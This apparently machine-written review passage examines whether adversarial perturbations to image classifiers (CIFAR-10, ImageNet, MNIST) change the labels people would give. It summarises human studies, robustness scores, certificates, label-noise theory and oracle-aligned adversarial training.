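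Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog" or "spider" and "snake". For comparison, the experimenters also flipped the attack's pattern upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped pattern is just as strong but no longer lines up with the object. It changed the answers of two further networks on at most 1.5% of images, while the unflipped pattern fooled them on 57% to 89%.

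People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures. Each person did up to three of the two-label tasks, and accuracy was lower with the attack than with the flipped pattern in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and task. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) estimate the average increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. Their participant numbers for this experiment match the earlier ones exactly, so they probably reanalysed the same data rather than repeating the experiment.

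People who mislabel a picture after 70 milliseconds might still give it the original label with more time. The experimenters chose a budget that they judged small enough for people with unlimited time to keep giving the original label. They report that people generally do, but give little direct evidence. In a follow-up survey by email, 13 participants took a longer look at one picture, a spider that people had often mistaken for a snake. The experimenters also show a picture, not used in the experiment, of a cat that already resembled a dog and looks more like one after a change of only 8, even on long viewing.

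Veerabadran and colleagues measured accuracy without a time limit in a version of the cat and dog task. People chose the wrong label for 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of those with the control pattern. The attack's direction therefore accounts for about 4.6 percentage points of error, and the remaining errors would probably have occurred with any pattern of that strength. With only two options, some correct answers may have been guesses. If every error came from a guess, and guesses were right half the time, people recognized about 73% of the attacked pictures and 82% of the controls.

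Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong pattern may have caused these extra errors by covering the parts of a picture that distinguish cats from dogs, rather than by making cats look like dogs. Either way, the picture becomes harder to label correctly, so the attack is less likely to be feasible.

### A shift in choices is not a changed label

Veerabadran and colleagues also looked for effects at smaller budgets, from 2 to 16 on the 0–255 scale, again without a time limit. In one experiment, they showed people two copies of a photograph that contained neither a sheep nor a chair. The attack had pushed one copy towards "sheep" and the other towards "chair". Participants had to say which copy looked more like a sheep or, in other trials, more like a chair.

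People chose the copy that matched the networks' answer about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected if the patterns meant nothing to them. A second experiment, which compared an attacked copy with one carrying the mirror image of the same pattern, gave the same range. In a third, both copies showed the class in the question, but the attack had made one more typical of that class and the other less typical. People chose the more typical copy 3 to 5 points more often than chance. Nearly 400 people took part in each experiment, and the effect grew with the budget.

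This is good evidence that people respond to the patterns, but almost no evidence about whether the images keep their label, since everyone may still give both copies the original label. The task could also fail to detect a real loss of label. If an attack made both copies unrecognisable, people would choose between them at random, just as they would if the attack had no effect.

Images that fool several networks may not influence people even this much. Dujmović and colleagues showed people adversarial images that several networks had confidently given the same label, and people seldom agreed with that label.

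### A robust model on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked the labels of every image that a robust model misclassified under attack. They had trained a large network on CIFAR-10 photographs and many more synthetic ones, setting a new robustness record on that dataset. They ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes modified versions of PGD, on the 10,000 test images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Under attack, the model classified 7,371 images correctly and 2,629 incorrectly.

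Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images. They worked at their own pace, chose from the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They labelled the unaltered versions afterwards, so that seeing the originals could not influence their labels for the attacked ones. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images, as a fourth rater.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the reference label, or if one human did so with high confidence. One unsure answer was not enough, because people often guess correctly. The raters' answers gave the following counts.

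| Outcome | Images | Share of the 2,629 | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,902 | 72.3% | 19.0% |
| Invalid | 727 | 27.7% | 7.3% |
| Invalid, with a clear wrong class | about 284 | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| Invalid, with no clear object | about 443 | 16.9% | 4.4% |

For 39% of the invalid images, a majority of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. The attack appeared to have added features of birds, deer or dogs to these images. In the rest, it had blurred or warped the object so much that the raters could not make out the labelled class.

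Addepalli and colleagues treated changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible after inspecting selected pictures. The systematic check shows that changes of this size can alter the label, at least when the attacked model is very robust.

### How reliable is the figure of 727?

Some of these images may have been hard to label before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues' figures imply that, on average, raters gave the reference label to about 64% of the attacked images. They describe this as 25% lower than on the originals, so accuracy on the originals was about 85% if they mean a relative fall, or 89% if they mean percentage points. The raters therefore mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the images even without an attack. Every rater's accuracy fell by at least 21%, so the attack caused most of the errors. But they do not report how many originals would fail their test for validity, so we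 cannot subtract those from the 727.

The 2,629 images include 632 that the model misclassified before any attack (6.32% of the test set), because a standard robustness score counts those as failures too. The attack therefore turned a correct answer into a wrong one on about 1,997 images. If all 727 invalid images were among these, 36% of the attack's real successes would have lost their original label. If the invalid images instead included all 632 earlier errors, the figure would be only 5%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the published counts are not enough to determine the true share.

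The sample of images is large enough that chance in selecting them matters little, with a 95% Wilson interval of 26.0% to 29.4% for the invalid share. The panel is a bigger source of uncertainty because it consists of three colleagues who know the dataset and the purpose of the study, and they may share habits that other people lack. Adding more images would not correct this. Bartoldson et al. acknowledge that the panel is small and put some of the images in a public online quiz so that others could add to the estimate.

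However, the raters tended to make errors on the same images. If the three humans had each been right 64% of the time and GPT-4 44% of the time (its actual score), and their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on only about 3% of the images. Adding every image that only one rater got right, and assuming that this rater was never a confident human, would raise the invalid share to only about 19%. The actual share was 27.7%, which is too high for independent errors. We would expect such clustering if those images were hard to recognise, whether because of the attack or because the original was already unclear.

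The validity rule also accepts some images that a majority vote would reject. If two people and GPT-4 call an attacked horse a dog, but the third person confidently calls it a horse, the image is valid. An image is also valid if GPT-4 and just one person, even an unsure one, give the original label. A majority vote would probably give a higher invalid share, although this rule can also wrongly reject an image that one unsure person had really recognised.

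Nobody labelled the other 7,371 attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues assume that people would classify them all correctly because the network did. But a robust model can still output the original label after the correct label has changed, as some did with the edited MNIST digits. If that happened here, the attack changed the correct label of more than 7.3% of the test set. The share of successful attacks that kept the label would stay the same, because none of the attacks on these images succeeded.

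### The house that became a road

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports similar changes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. He attacked a defence he had helped design, which combines predictions from many layers of a network and several resolutions of the same image. Within a budget of 8/255, his attack changed the classifier's prediction from "house" to "road" on one image and from "sea" to "mountain" on another. He showed the two attacked images to a lecture audience with a short list of possible classes, and most people chose the same new labels as the classifier.

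Fort writes that successful attacks on this defence affected people in similar ways "not infrequently", but he gives no rate, and we can't estimate one from two chosen pictures. People may also have been more likely to answer "road" and "mountain" because they chose from a short list of classes instead of naming the scene themselves. As a designer of the defence, Fort has an interest in showing that some of its apparent failures are not failures. The example does show that labels can change within the standard budget on a second dataset and with a different kind of defence.

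Fort mainly wanted to correct an earlier evaluation by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who had reported that their attack broke the defence almost completely. Their attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. The projection correctly limited the change within each round to 8/255, but each new round started from the previous round's attacked image and measured the change from there. The total change could therefore reach 20 × 8/255 = 160/255. Fort measured about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and shows one picture that had changed by 83/255. A change of that size can obscure the original picture with noise. Estimates of how often an attack keeps the label should therefore use the measured distance between the final image and the original, not the stated budget.

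### Larger photographs and larger budgets

CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so a small change can make them hard to recognise. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used 224×224-pixel photographs of animals. They used PGD with ℓ2 budgets of up to 50 to attack four versions of ResNet-50. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

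Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the person then had unlimited time to choose one of nine categories, such as "dog", "frog" or "crab". Some trials showed a simple circle or triangle, which nobody should miss, and the researchers used errors on these trials to correct for careless answers.

Attacks on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers, even at a budget of 30. But when the attacks were made on the network trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers at a budget of 30 no longer matched the original category. Someone guessing among nine categories would pick the original one about 11% of the time, so the remaining 10% is no more than we would expect if people could not see the original animal at all.

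In a second experiment, the attack aimed for a chosen category. At a budget of 30, people picked that category 60% of the time when the pictures came from the networks trained with budgets of 3 or 10. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target category, within the same budget, did not have this effect. The attack must therefore have used the budget far more efficiently than blending did, and it often produced a recognisable animal of another kind.

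Adversarial training with a larger budget did not always make the attacks more effective on people. The network trained with a budget of 3 produced stronger effects than the one trained with 1 and, at any given attack budget, stronger effects than the one trained with 10.

A budget of 30 is large by the usual standards. For a picture of this size, a change within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most about 12.2, and a change within 4/255 at most about 6.1. But Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people can still recognise objects after random changes of length 30, so the size of the change alone does not explain the result. The targeted attack began to work at much smaller budgets. For the network trained with a budget of 3, the probability that people chose the target category passed 10% at a budget of about 9, which is between the limits of 6.1 and 12.2.

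These results do not show that attacks within 8/255 often change the labels of large photographs. At a budget of 9, most people still did not choose the target, and Gaziv and colleagues show the rates for most budgets only as curves. They also report that the change typically had to be about twice as large to alter people's answers as often as those of a second robust network. This leaves a range of budgets in which an attack can fool the network while most people still see the original animal, like the feasible range in the two-dimensional example.

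The short viewing time is a weaker objection here than in the experiment with 70-millisecond pictures, because the result was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds and nothing appeared after the picture to interfere with it. But viewing time was still limited, and people had no option to say they could not tell, so some of the 90% may be guesses about unclear pictures.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, 2026) shows that robust models still often disagree with people. Reznik tested people on images designed to make two models disagree with each other. The 17 robust models not used to make the images agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik did not measure how often an attack keeps the label, but his result helps explain why attacks on robust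 models still find many real mistakes.

### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that true adversarial examples for humans are extremely unlikely. Their example is a photograph of bananas that an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies correctly. A PGD attack can make the network answer "crocodile" without changing any pixel value by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change this small could make a person see a crocodile. They reason that people recognise objects mainly by shape, and a tiny change cannot alter an object's shape or boundaries very much.

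Wichmann and Geirhos also set conditions for an experiment that could prove them wrong. People would have to choose between "banana" and "crocodile" after looking directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, and the ℓ∞ change could not exceed 0.01. The experiment that showed pictures for 70 milliseconds does not qualify, because it allowed changes more than ten times as large, its pictures extended well beyond the centre of vision, and each pair of labels came from related classes, such as cats and dogs. They note that even without an attack, people in that experiment chose correctly only about 75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also exclude pictures that are already hard or ambiguous, because a network can be fooled on practically any picture.

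The other experiments do not meet these conditions either. Gaziv and colleagues used the most similar task. They showed pictures for 200 milliseconds in the centre of the screen and could often turn one kind of animal into a very different one. But their largest effects needed an ℓ2 budget of 30, while changing every value of a picture this size by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 norm of only about 3.9. Bartoldson and colleagues allowed changes of 8/255, or about 0.031, on much smaller pictures, and studied only the images on which the model had failed. The smallest budget in the paired-picture experiments, 2/255, is within the limit, but those experiments measured slight preferences rather than changed labels.

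The strict conjecture has therefore not been refuted. However, it does not cover ordinary research budgets such as 8/255, which is about three times its limit, so attacks of that size may still change the labels people give. Even within the limit, an attack can lose the label without turning bananas into a crocodile. Making an unclear picture slightly less clear is enough, as is making a cat that already resembles a dog look slightly more like one.

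It is also unclear what would count as fooling people who have unlimited time, since the reference labels come from their answers. If an attack disrupts human perception, as Gaziv and colleagues describe, the picture no longer deserves its old label when it is used to evaluate a classifier.

### The rates compared

The experiments used different pictures, tasks and rules for counting a label as kept, so differences between rows do not come from the attacked model alone. Two rows from Gaziv and colleagues report experiments that differ only in how the attacked network was trained.

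| Attacked model | Data and budget | Task | Share of labels kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks, mostly ordinary training | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 32/255 | Two labels, about 70 ms | No exact share stated; errors 4 to 9 points higher than with the control pattern | *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*; Veerabadran and colleagues |
| Group of networks | Cats and dogs, ℓ∞ 32/255 | Two labels, no time limit | 86.5% (control pattern: 91.1%) | Veerabadran and colleagues |
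| Group of networks | Photographs, ℓ∞ 2/255 to 16/255 | Choose the copy more like a given class, no time limit | Not measured | Veerabadran and colleagues |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Animal photographs, ℓ2 30 | Nine labels, 200 ms | Nearly all; no exact share stated | Gaziv and colleagues |
| Robust ResNet-50, trained with ℓ2 3 | Animal photographs, ℓ2 30 | Nine labels, 200 ms | About 10% | Gaziv and colleagues |
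| Robust ResNet-50, trained with ℓ2 3 | Animal photographs, ℓ2 below 30 | Nine labels, 200 ms | Shown only as a curve | Gaziv and colleagues |
| Robust network | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Ten labels, no time limit | 72.3% of the images the model got wrong | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| Multi-resolution defence | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Short list of labels, lecture audience | Unknown; both pictures shown lost their labels | Fort |

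## What do infeasible examples do to robustness scores, certificates and training?

A robustness score is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under attack, and scoring normally uses the original labels. If an attack has turned a picture of a horse into one of a dog, scoring counts the correct label, "dog", as an error.

A robust CIFAR-10 network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues gave the original label for 7,371 of the 10,000 test images under attack, a score of 73.71%. The raters found 727 of its 2,629 failures invalid, meaning that the picture no longer showed its labelled class. The team removed those 727 images and recalculated the score as 7,371/9,273, or 79.49%.

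| | All images | Without the invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Gap | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the images raises the network's score by almost 6 points and the estimated human score by 6, so the network gets no closer to human performance.

The estimate for people rests partly on an assumption. The average rater gave the original label to about 1,675 of the 2,629 images the network got wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label the other 7,371 correctly, which gives 9,046 out of 10,000, and they present this as an upper bound. The attack targeted the network, so the estimate doesn't measure how people would perform against attacks aimed at them. The second estimate is below 100% because an image needed only one confident rater to count as valid, and the average rater mislabelled about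 330 of the 1,902 valid images.

The figure of 79.49% also assumes that the network would do as well on the 727 omitted photographs as on the rest. The attack produced only one picture for each photograph, and if that picture is invalid, we don't know whether a feasible attack on the same photograph would have worked. A different change might fool the network and leave the horse recognisable. If such a change exists for all 727 photographs, the network's score should stay at 73.71%. If none exists for any of them and the network labels all the originals correctly, its score should be 80.98%, or 8,098 images.

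### Comparing networks after removing images

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the test images that AutoAttack can make invalid. However, AutoAttack changes an image differently for each network, so the same image may lose its label in an attack on one network and keep it in an attack on another.

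Removing a fixed list of photographs favours the network whose failures were used to make the list. That network failed on all 727, so it loses no correct answers when they are removed. Suppose a second network labels 7,400 attacked images correctly, slightly more than the first, and 100 of those come from the 727 photographs. After the removal, it has 7,300 correct answers out of 9,273, or 78.7%, and scores lower than the first network.

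Raters could instead judge each network's attacked images separately. This would be fairer, but each new entry would need its own human study, and the networks would no longer be tested on the same photographs. Raters would also have to check the attacked images that each network gets right, since some of those may have lost their labels too.

### Where the ceiling of 90% comes from

Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted how far robustness could rise with larger networks and more data. They trained networks with different numbers of parameters, N, on different numbers of synthetic images, D, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

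L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. For hypothetical synthetic images of perfect quality, they estimated A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. A second fit converts the loss into accuracy under attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

With 316 million parameters and 100 million images, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.14 and 0.48, so the predicted accuracy is about 74%. With unlimited parameters and images, only the 0.48 term remains, and the predicted accuracy rises to about 90%. Approaching this limit would take a huge amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 2024-era graphics processors.

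The limit is very close to the estimate of 90.46% for people, and Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that invalid images explain both. This is plausible, but the close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because another formula they fitted gives E = 0.52, which converts to about 87%. Both formulas extrapolate well beyond the best network anyone had trained. The predicted accuracies are also for a PGD attack slightly weaker than AutoAttack, so the equivalent AutoAttack scores would be about a point lower.

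Human errors also need not cap a network's score. The benchmark counts the original label as correct, so a network gets the point if it still answers "horse" when the altered picture shows a dog. A network could therefore score higher than people by ignoring changes that alter the correct label. Researchers have built networks like this for MNIST.

### Certificates prove a constant answer

A certificate proves that the model's answer stays the same throughout the budget, but the proof does not involve the reference labeller. The answer is therefore correct throughout the budget only if the label also stays the same.

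Tramèr and colleagues tested a published MNIST network on the digits they had edited to change people's answers. For 87% of the test images, its certificate guarantees that the network gives the original label whatever an attacker does within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4.

| Edits within ℓ∞ 0.4 | Edits that changed the label | Network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 automated | 37% | 63% |
| 50 by hand | 88% | 12% |

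The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63% for the automated edits. A network that never changed its answer would score almost exactly as shown in the last column, since it would be right only when the label stayed the same. The certified network came close to this, giving the original label for 96% of the automated edits. Its 12% on the hand-made edits is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve.

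The certificate even guarantees some of these mistakes. If the network's answer can't change within the budget but an edit within that budget changes the digit's label, the network must be wrong about the edited digit. At least 87% of digits have a certified answer. If the 50 hand-edited digits are typical, a person could change the label of about 88% of digits by editing them within the budget, so at least 75% must belong to both groups. The network's robust accuracy at this budget is then at most 25% under the error-region definition, which compares the answer with the altered image's own label.

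The proof is sound, and the certificate is still useful because it rules out every label-preserving attack within the budget on the certified images. That is all the definition of Suggala and colleagues requires. But 87% is not the network's accuracy on every image within the budget.

### Ordinary and robust networks on the edited digits

Tramèr and colleagues also compared an ordinary network with five robust models on the edits that had changed people's most common answer. All six were 99% accurate on unedited digits. The table shows how often each gave the new label.

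| Model | ℓ0 edits | ℓ∞ edits, 0.3 | ℓ∞ edits, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

An asterisk marks edits outside the budget the model's designers had in mind, so those figures do not show the defence failing at what it was designed to do. The ordinary network still did best in every column. Among the robust models, Binary-ABS and the network trained with ℓ∞ 0.3 resist ordinary ℓ∞ attacks best, but they did worst on the ℓ∞ edits. Binary-ABS had earlier scored 60% under attacks with a budget of 0.4, yet it agreed with people on only 8% of the edits of that size.

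All the models did worse on the smaller ℓ∞ edits than on the larger ones. The table includes only edits that changed people's answers, and a network is less likely to change its answer too when the edit is smaller. The 0.3 column also includes few images, because only about a fifth of the automated edits of that size changed the label.

These models differ in more than their robustness, so Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks that differed only in the training budget, from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the network's labels for the edited digits matched people's. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one. A network trained at 0.3 has little resistance to ordinary attacks at 0.4, but insensitivity to real changes extends to edits larger than the training budget. For example, a network trained at 0.2 did worse than the ordinary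 one on edits of 0.3 and above.

A network can learn to ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still be 99% accurate on clean MNIST images, because the dataset contains few of the in-between digits that would expose the problem. Its digits are centred and upright, with mostly black or white pixels. Some crude features also work within the dataset. For instance, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an 8, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.4 has little effect on it, though it would be a poor way to recognise an 8 in general.

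Tramèr and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts by slightly rotating and shifting the training digits before attacking them. As they had expected, this made robustness at large budgets harder to achieve. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did so less often than an ordinary network.

### When the network still sees an object and people do not

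A network can also keep its answer after people have stopped recognising anything in the picture. Borji introduced an attack with this effect in the 2022 paper *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, but assumed without testing that people would be unable to recognise the images. He tested this assumption with five people for a second paper of the same title, from July 2026.

The attack reverses two parts of PGD. Each step lowers the loss for the original label, and the projection moves the image to at least a chosen ℓ2 distance from the original. Borji applied it to CIFAR-10 images and, for comparison, added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to the same images. Participants could name one of the ten classes or answer "cannot tell".

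| ℓ2 distance | Network, attacked | People, attacked | People, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 44% |
| 12 | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 5% |

At a distance of 16, people chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time, while the network kept the original label with almost full confidence. The study is very small, with only 12 to 23 judgements behind each figure for attacked images, and the 95% interval for the 8% figure runs from 0 to 25%. But the fall from 88% to 8% is much too large to be due to chance. People found the noisy pictures about as hard as the attacked ones, so the size of the change probably accounts for most of their difficulty. The direction of the attack explains why the network's answer stays the same.

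Adversarial training did not help. An adversarially trained network that was 45% accurate under ordinary PGD attacks kept the same prediction on every image at the largest distance, as did the undefended network. Across the defences that Borji tested on CIFAR-10, resistance to ordinary attacks was almost uncorrelated with resistance to this attack (−0.02).

This failure matters little for standard robustness scores, because an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.74 on CIFAR-10, and people were as accurate at 2.5 as on the originals. It also differs from the failure on the edited digits, which had a new correct label that the network missed. Most of the noisy pictures have no correct label, so the definitions that exclude unrecognisable images do not count the network's answer as an error. The failure is still a problem for anyone who uses the network's confidence to decide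 when to trust it.

### Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Researchers have often found that robust models are less accurate on clean images, and some have argued that this trade-off is unavoidable. Suggala and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the trade-off disappears if perturbations that change an image's true label do not count as attacks.

Let R(h) be the error rate of a classifier h on clean data, and R_adv(h) the share of images that h labels correctly but that a label-preserving change within the budget makes it get wrong. Training aims to minimise a weighted sum of the two:

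R(h) + λ · R_adv(h)

Theorem 1 assumes that h can be any function and that the reference labeller c is Bayes optimal, meaning that c always chooses the most probable label, so no classifier makes fewer errors on average. The theorem then states that, for any weight λ ≥ 0, every classifier with the lowest possible sum is also Bayes optimal.

The labeller c has the lowest possible R by assumption. Its R_adv is zero, because a change that preserves the label does not change c's answer. Since R_adv can't be negative, c minimises both terms. Any classifier with the same total must also have the same error rate as c, so robustness does not reduce accuracy. Suggala and colleagues extend the result to the logistic loss, which is easier to minimise than a count of errors, provided that the more probable label's probability always exceeds one half by at least a fixed amount.

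Theorems 2 and 3 concern the usual objective, which also penalises a classifier for following a real change of label. The result still holds if some Bayes optimal rule almost never gives different labels to points within ε of each other. Suggala and colleagues call this the margin condition. Theorem 4 shows that the condition is necessary. If no Bayes optimal rule satisfies it and λ is large enough, the best classifier under the usual objective is less accurate than a Bayes optimal rule.

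They illustrate this with points in two squares, one to the left and one to the right of a dividing line. Each square is two units wide and centred two units from the line, so the nearest points are one unit from it. In each square, 30% of the points have the other square's label, so no classifier can have an error rate below 30%. For linear classifiers trained with ℓ∞ budgets up to 1, the error rate stayed at 30%. With larger budgets it could rise, but only if λ was large.

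Suggala and colleagues considered the margin condition unlikely to hold for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and left the question open for the smaller budgets in common use. Bartoldson and colleagues' raters took some attacked images for another class, which suggests that the condition fails for some photographs even at 8/255, or about 0.031. Theorem 4 does not give the size of λ at which such failures harm accuracy.

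The assumption that people are Bayes optimal is also a strong one. In Addepalli and colleagues' toy data, for example, a labeller who reads only the strong feature is not Bayes optimal, because a classifier that uses the many weak features makes fewer errors. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off returns in such cases, and a large λ moves the classifier towards the labeller's less accurate rule. If the Bayes optimal rule supplied the labels instead, most attacks on the weak features would count as changing the label, even though the person reading the strong feature would see no change.

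### What the theorems leave out

Under Theorem 1, a classifier with the lowest possible error rate would also be robust if there is only one optimal rule. Suggala and colleagues explain why ordinary training is still not enough in practice. It uses a finite set of examples and a limited family of functions, so it finds a classifier that is at best nearly optimal.

A nearly optimal classifier can be fragile. In one example, only a few features matter, and the classifier gives a tiny weight to each of many irrelevant ones. Its error rate is within 2 percentage points of the optimum, but small changes to all the irrelevant features add up, so an attacker can fool it on at least 95% of inputs without changing the true label. The attacker needs a smaller ℓ∞ budget as the number of irrelevant features grows.

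Unlimited data would not always help either. If the irrelevant features are always zero in the data, their weights don't affect accuracy, so many different rules are optimal. Gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes the random initial weights on these features. Suggala and colleagues prove that it can therefore leave the classifier open to attack on at least 95% of examples, even when the classifier makes no errors on clean data. They conclude that adversarial training is still necessary.

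Robust models have so far been less accurate than ordinary networks on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary networks of the same design. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, no robust model matched its ordinary counterpart's clean accuracy, and the gaps for directly matched designs ranged from 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The theorems concern ideal classifiers, so this result does not contradict them. The gap could come from too little data, networks that are too small, or training labels that no longer fit the attacked images, but the comparison cannot separate these causes.

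### How attacks create wrong training labels

If an attack during adversarial training makes an image of a frog look like a deer, the network learns to classify the altered image as a frog, because the training label does not change.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats this as a case of label noise, the usual term for wrong labels in a training set. Suppose 95% of people would call a certain kind of image a frog and 5% a deer, and that after an attack the split is 60% to 40%. Adversarial training keeps the old labels, so out of 100 such images about 95 have the label "frog", when only 60 should. At least 35 labels must be wrong. In general, the share of wrong labels is at least the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

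½ (|0.95 − 0.60| + |0.05 − 0.40|) = 0.35

An attack can add label noise even if it preserves the majority label, as in this example, where most people would still call the attacked image a frog. A change that leaves the label probabilities as they were adds no label noise.

The paper first derives this for an attack on an ideal classifier that outputs the true label probabilities. Such an attack has to change what the image shows, which attacks on ordinary networks seldom do. We therefore expect little label noise early in adversarial training and more as the network becomes robust.

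There is little direct evidence from real training images. Bartoldson and colleagues show one CIFAR-10 horse after the ten-step PGD attack they used in training. The picture could pass for a horse, a dog or something in between. They suggest that researchers could remove invalid images from training as well as from tests, but did not measure how many there are.

Wrong labels can sometimes help training. *NoiLIn* (2021) reports that deliberately adding them can reduce robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. Adversarial training needed at least 40% wrong labels for this. Random wrong labels may help by stopping a network from becoming overconfident, whereas an attack that draws deer features on frogs and keeps the label "frog" does harm by teaching the network to ignore deer features.

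Larger training budgets should make the conflict worse. Addepalli and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with four existing methods, using budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. They found that some images start to lose their labels at 16/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy, trained at 8/255 | Clean accuracy, trained at 16/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255, trained at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255, trained at 16/255 |
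|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 81.1% | 64.9% | 48.6% | 46.2% |
| AWP | 80.5% | 71.6% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| TRADES | 80.5% | 75.3% | 49.4% | 35.1% |
| FAT | 84.4% | 75.3% | 48.1% | 47.3% |

Every method lost accuracy on clean images, and none gained robustness at the smaller budget. Addepalli and colleagues blame the conflicting labels. These probably contribute, but larger changes are also harder to resist even when every label stays correct. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

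### Oracle-aligned training

Addepalli and colleagues propose oracle-aligned adversarial training, which stops training the model to predict the original label when the attacked image may no longer have it. Asking people to label images during training would be far too slow, so the method uses two kinds of attack: one that should produce mostly label-changing images and one that should produce mostly label-preserving images. With a maximum budget of 16/255, it works as follows.

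1. Training begins with attacks of 4/255 and raises the budget gradually. Up to 12/255, the network learns to give attacked images the same probabilities as the originals, much as in existing methods.
2. Above 12/255, the training alternates between the two kinds of attack. For one kind, the program runs PGD with a budget of at least 16/255 to make a strongly changed image, x + δ̂. It then projects the change back to the current budget to get a milder one, x + δ̃.
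3. The network learns to give the milder image a mixture of two of its own answers, α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ̂), where f gives the probabilities for each class. Suppose α is 0.8, and the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.2 for the strongly changed image. The target for "frog" is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.
4. For the other kind of attack, the program raises the classification loss while keeping the perceptual distance LPIPS low. These images should still look like the originals, so the network learns to give them the same probabilities as the originals.

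The LPIPS measure in the last step uses an averaged copy of the network being trained. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS could distinguish label-changing images from label-preserving ones when built on an adversarially trained network, but not when built on an ordinary network, as it usually is.

They compared the method with AWP, the best existing method on RobustBench that used no extra training data. The small and large budgets were 4/255 and 12/255 for SVHN, and 8/255 and 16/255 for the other datasets, including Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. For the large budgets, they used two gradient-free attacks, Square and RayS, because these seemed to preserve labels.

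| Dataset | Method | Clean | AutoAttack, small budget | Gradient-free attacks, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 85.4% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Oracle-aligned | 85.3% | 58.0% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | AWP | 62.7% | 29.6% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Oracle-aligned | 65.7% | 30.4% | 17.2% |
| SVHN | AWP | 91.9% | 75.7% | 35.5% |
| SVHN | Oracle-aligned | 94.6% | 78.0% | 39.2% |
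| Imagenette | AWP | 82.7% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Imagenette | Oracle-aligned | 83.0% | 59.3% | 48.0% |

Robustness improved with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 and SVHN clean accuracy rose by about 3 points. The advantage over AWP was larger on high-contrast images, which tend to keep their labels at large perturbation budgets. We would expect this if the method mainly improves resistance to label-preserving attacks.

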